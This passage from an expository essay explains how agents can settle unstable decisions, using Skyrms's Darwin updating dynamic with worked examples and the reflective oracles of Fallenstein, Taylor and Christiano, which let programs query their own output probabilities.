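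$$U_1 = -50p \quad\text{and}\quad U_2 = -100(1-p)$$

Neither act is a stable choice, because if the agent becomes certain of either one, the other looks better. Their expected values are equal only at $p = 2/3$, and Skyrms notes that no other probability is consistent with the agent knowing that it will choose an act with the highest expected value.

One of Skyrms's updating rules, the Darwin dynamic, multiplies an act's probability by the act's value and divides by the average value of the current mixture. The rule needs positive values, so let us add 100 to every payoff, which doesn't change which act is better. The values become $100 - 50p$ and $100p$, and the next probability of act 1 is

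$$p' = \frac{p(100-50p)}{p(100-50p) + (1-p)\,100p} = \frac{2-p}{4-3p}$$

These are the first five steps from two starting points:

| Step | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 63.6% | 78.9% |
| 3 | 65.2% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 68.9% |

Both sequences approach 2/3. The steps have to be gradual, because an agent that jumped to whichever act currently looked better would alternate between the two forever. The rule also can't move an agent that starts out certain, because multiplying a probability of zero gives zero.

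The absent-minded driver's problem has the same structure. Rabinowicz notes that such a driver needs to estimate his behaviour at the other junction, and that the estimate applies equally to the choice he is making now. Suppose he expects to continue with probability $q$ at the other junction, so that his probability of being at the first one is $1/(1+q)$. Leaving is worth 4 if he is at the second junction and nothing at the first. Continuing is worth $4 - 3q$ at the first and 1 at the second. The expected values are

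$$U_{\text{leave}} = \frac{4q}{1+q} \quad\text{and}\quad U_{\text{continue}} = \frac{4-2q}{1+q}$$

These are in the same proportion as $100q$ and $100 - 50q$, so the driver goes through the same steps under the Darwin rule. He ends up at 2/3, which was also the best plan he could make in the bar.

Feedback can also lead to a poor choice, even when the agent predicts that choice correctly. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" that rewards the agent for doing what it predicted, with 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. An agent that starts out 90% likely to choose act 1 values act 1 at 0.9 and act 2 at 0.2. Under the Darwin rule, its probability of act 1 rises to 97.6% and then to 99.9%. It correctly predicts act 1 and receives 1. If its initial probability of act 1 had been below 2/3, the rule would have led it to act 2, and it would have received 2. Harper makes a similar criticism with a game in which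 the rule, starting from equal probabilities, settles on an equilibrium that rational players should reject.

Schwarz raises a different problem, using a story in which Death tries to predict which of two places a man will flee to. The more the man leans towards one place, the more likely he is to think Death is waiting there, so he may end up undecided. In Schwarz's version, Death's sister kills anyone who ends up undecided. The man should then presumably just pick a place, even though neither choice is stable.

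The model also assumes that an agent would act on its final probabilities. A language model could settle on a probability of 2/3 for act 1 by this process and still choose it in 80% of runs, or in all of them.

### Programs that ask about their own output

Bob's contradiction disappears if he tosses a coin when the forecast is exactly 50%. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, turn this idea into a general method for programs that ask about their own output probabilities. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers. Theirs takes a program $M$, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability $p$, and answers whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. An answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. The oracle $O$ is reflective if

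$$P(M=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1 \text{ with certainty}$$

$$P(M=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0 \text{ with certainty}$$

When the two probabilities are exactly equal, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds are needed.

Their example is a program that asks whether it will output 1 more than half the time and then does the opposite:

$$M = 1 - O(M, 0.5)$$

Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The program then outputs 1 with probability $1 - x$. If $1 - x$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and the program would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer 0, and the program would always output 1. So $x$ must be 0.5. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may answer at random.

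The odds depend on the value the program asks about. If it asks about 0.7 instead, the same reasoning requires $1 - x = 0.7$, so the oracle must answer 1 in 30% of calls. Each call is independent of the others, even when the question is the same. A program can therefore learn how often it outputs 1 by asking about different values of $p$, but it can't learn what it will output this time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. The proof uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows a function to have a range of values at one point. In Bob's case, this fills the jump at 50% with a vertical line from 0 to 1, which has to cross the diagonal.

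An agent can decide between two acts by asking the oracle which has the higher expected value. If the values are tied, the oracle answers at random and the agent follows that answer. Suppose the mean demon predicts the choice by running the agent's program once more with new random draws. The agent can't always choose act 1, because the demon would then always punish act 1 and the oracle would have to answer that act 2 is better. The same reasoning rules out always choosing act 2. The oracle must therefore answer at random, with odds that make the agent choose act 1 two-thirds of the time.

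The same reasoning applies to several agents that predict one another. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, such as choosing heads or tails with equal probability in matching pennies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to let players reason about each other's strategies without an infinite regress.

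According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), some reflective oracles are limit computable. This means a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the oracle's answer probabilities, but it may never be able to determine how close the estimates are.

The oracle can answer questions about any program, but it has to randomise only when a program's output depends, directly or through other programs, on the oracle's answer about that program. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and never consults the oracle, a fixed answer works equally well even when the threshold is exactly 0.7. The agent facing the mean demon needs random answers from the oracle, but it doesn't need to be able to randomise, because it only does what the oracle recommends. A language model without an outside source of randomness like this would have to break the tie itself, with the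 right odds.
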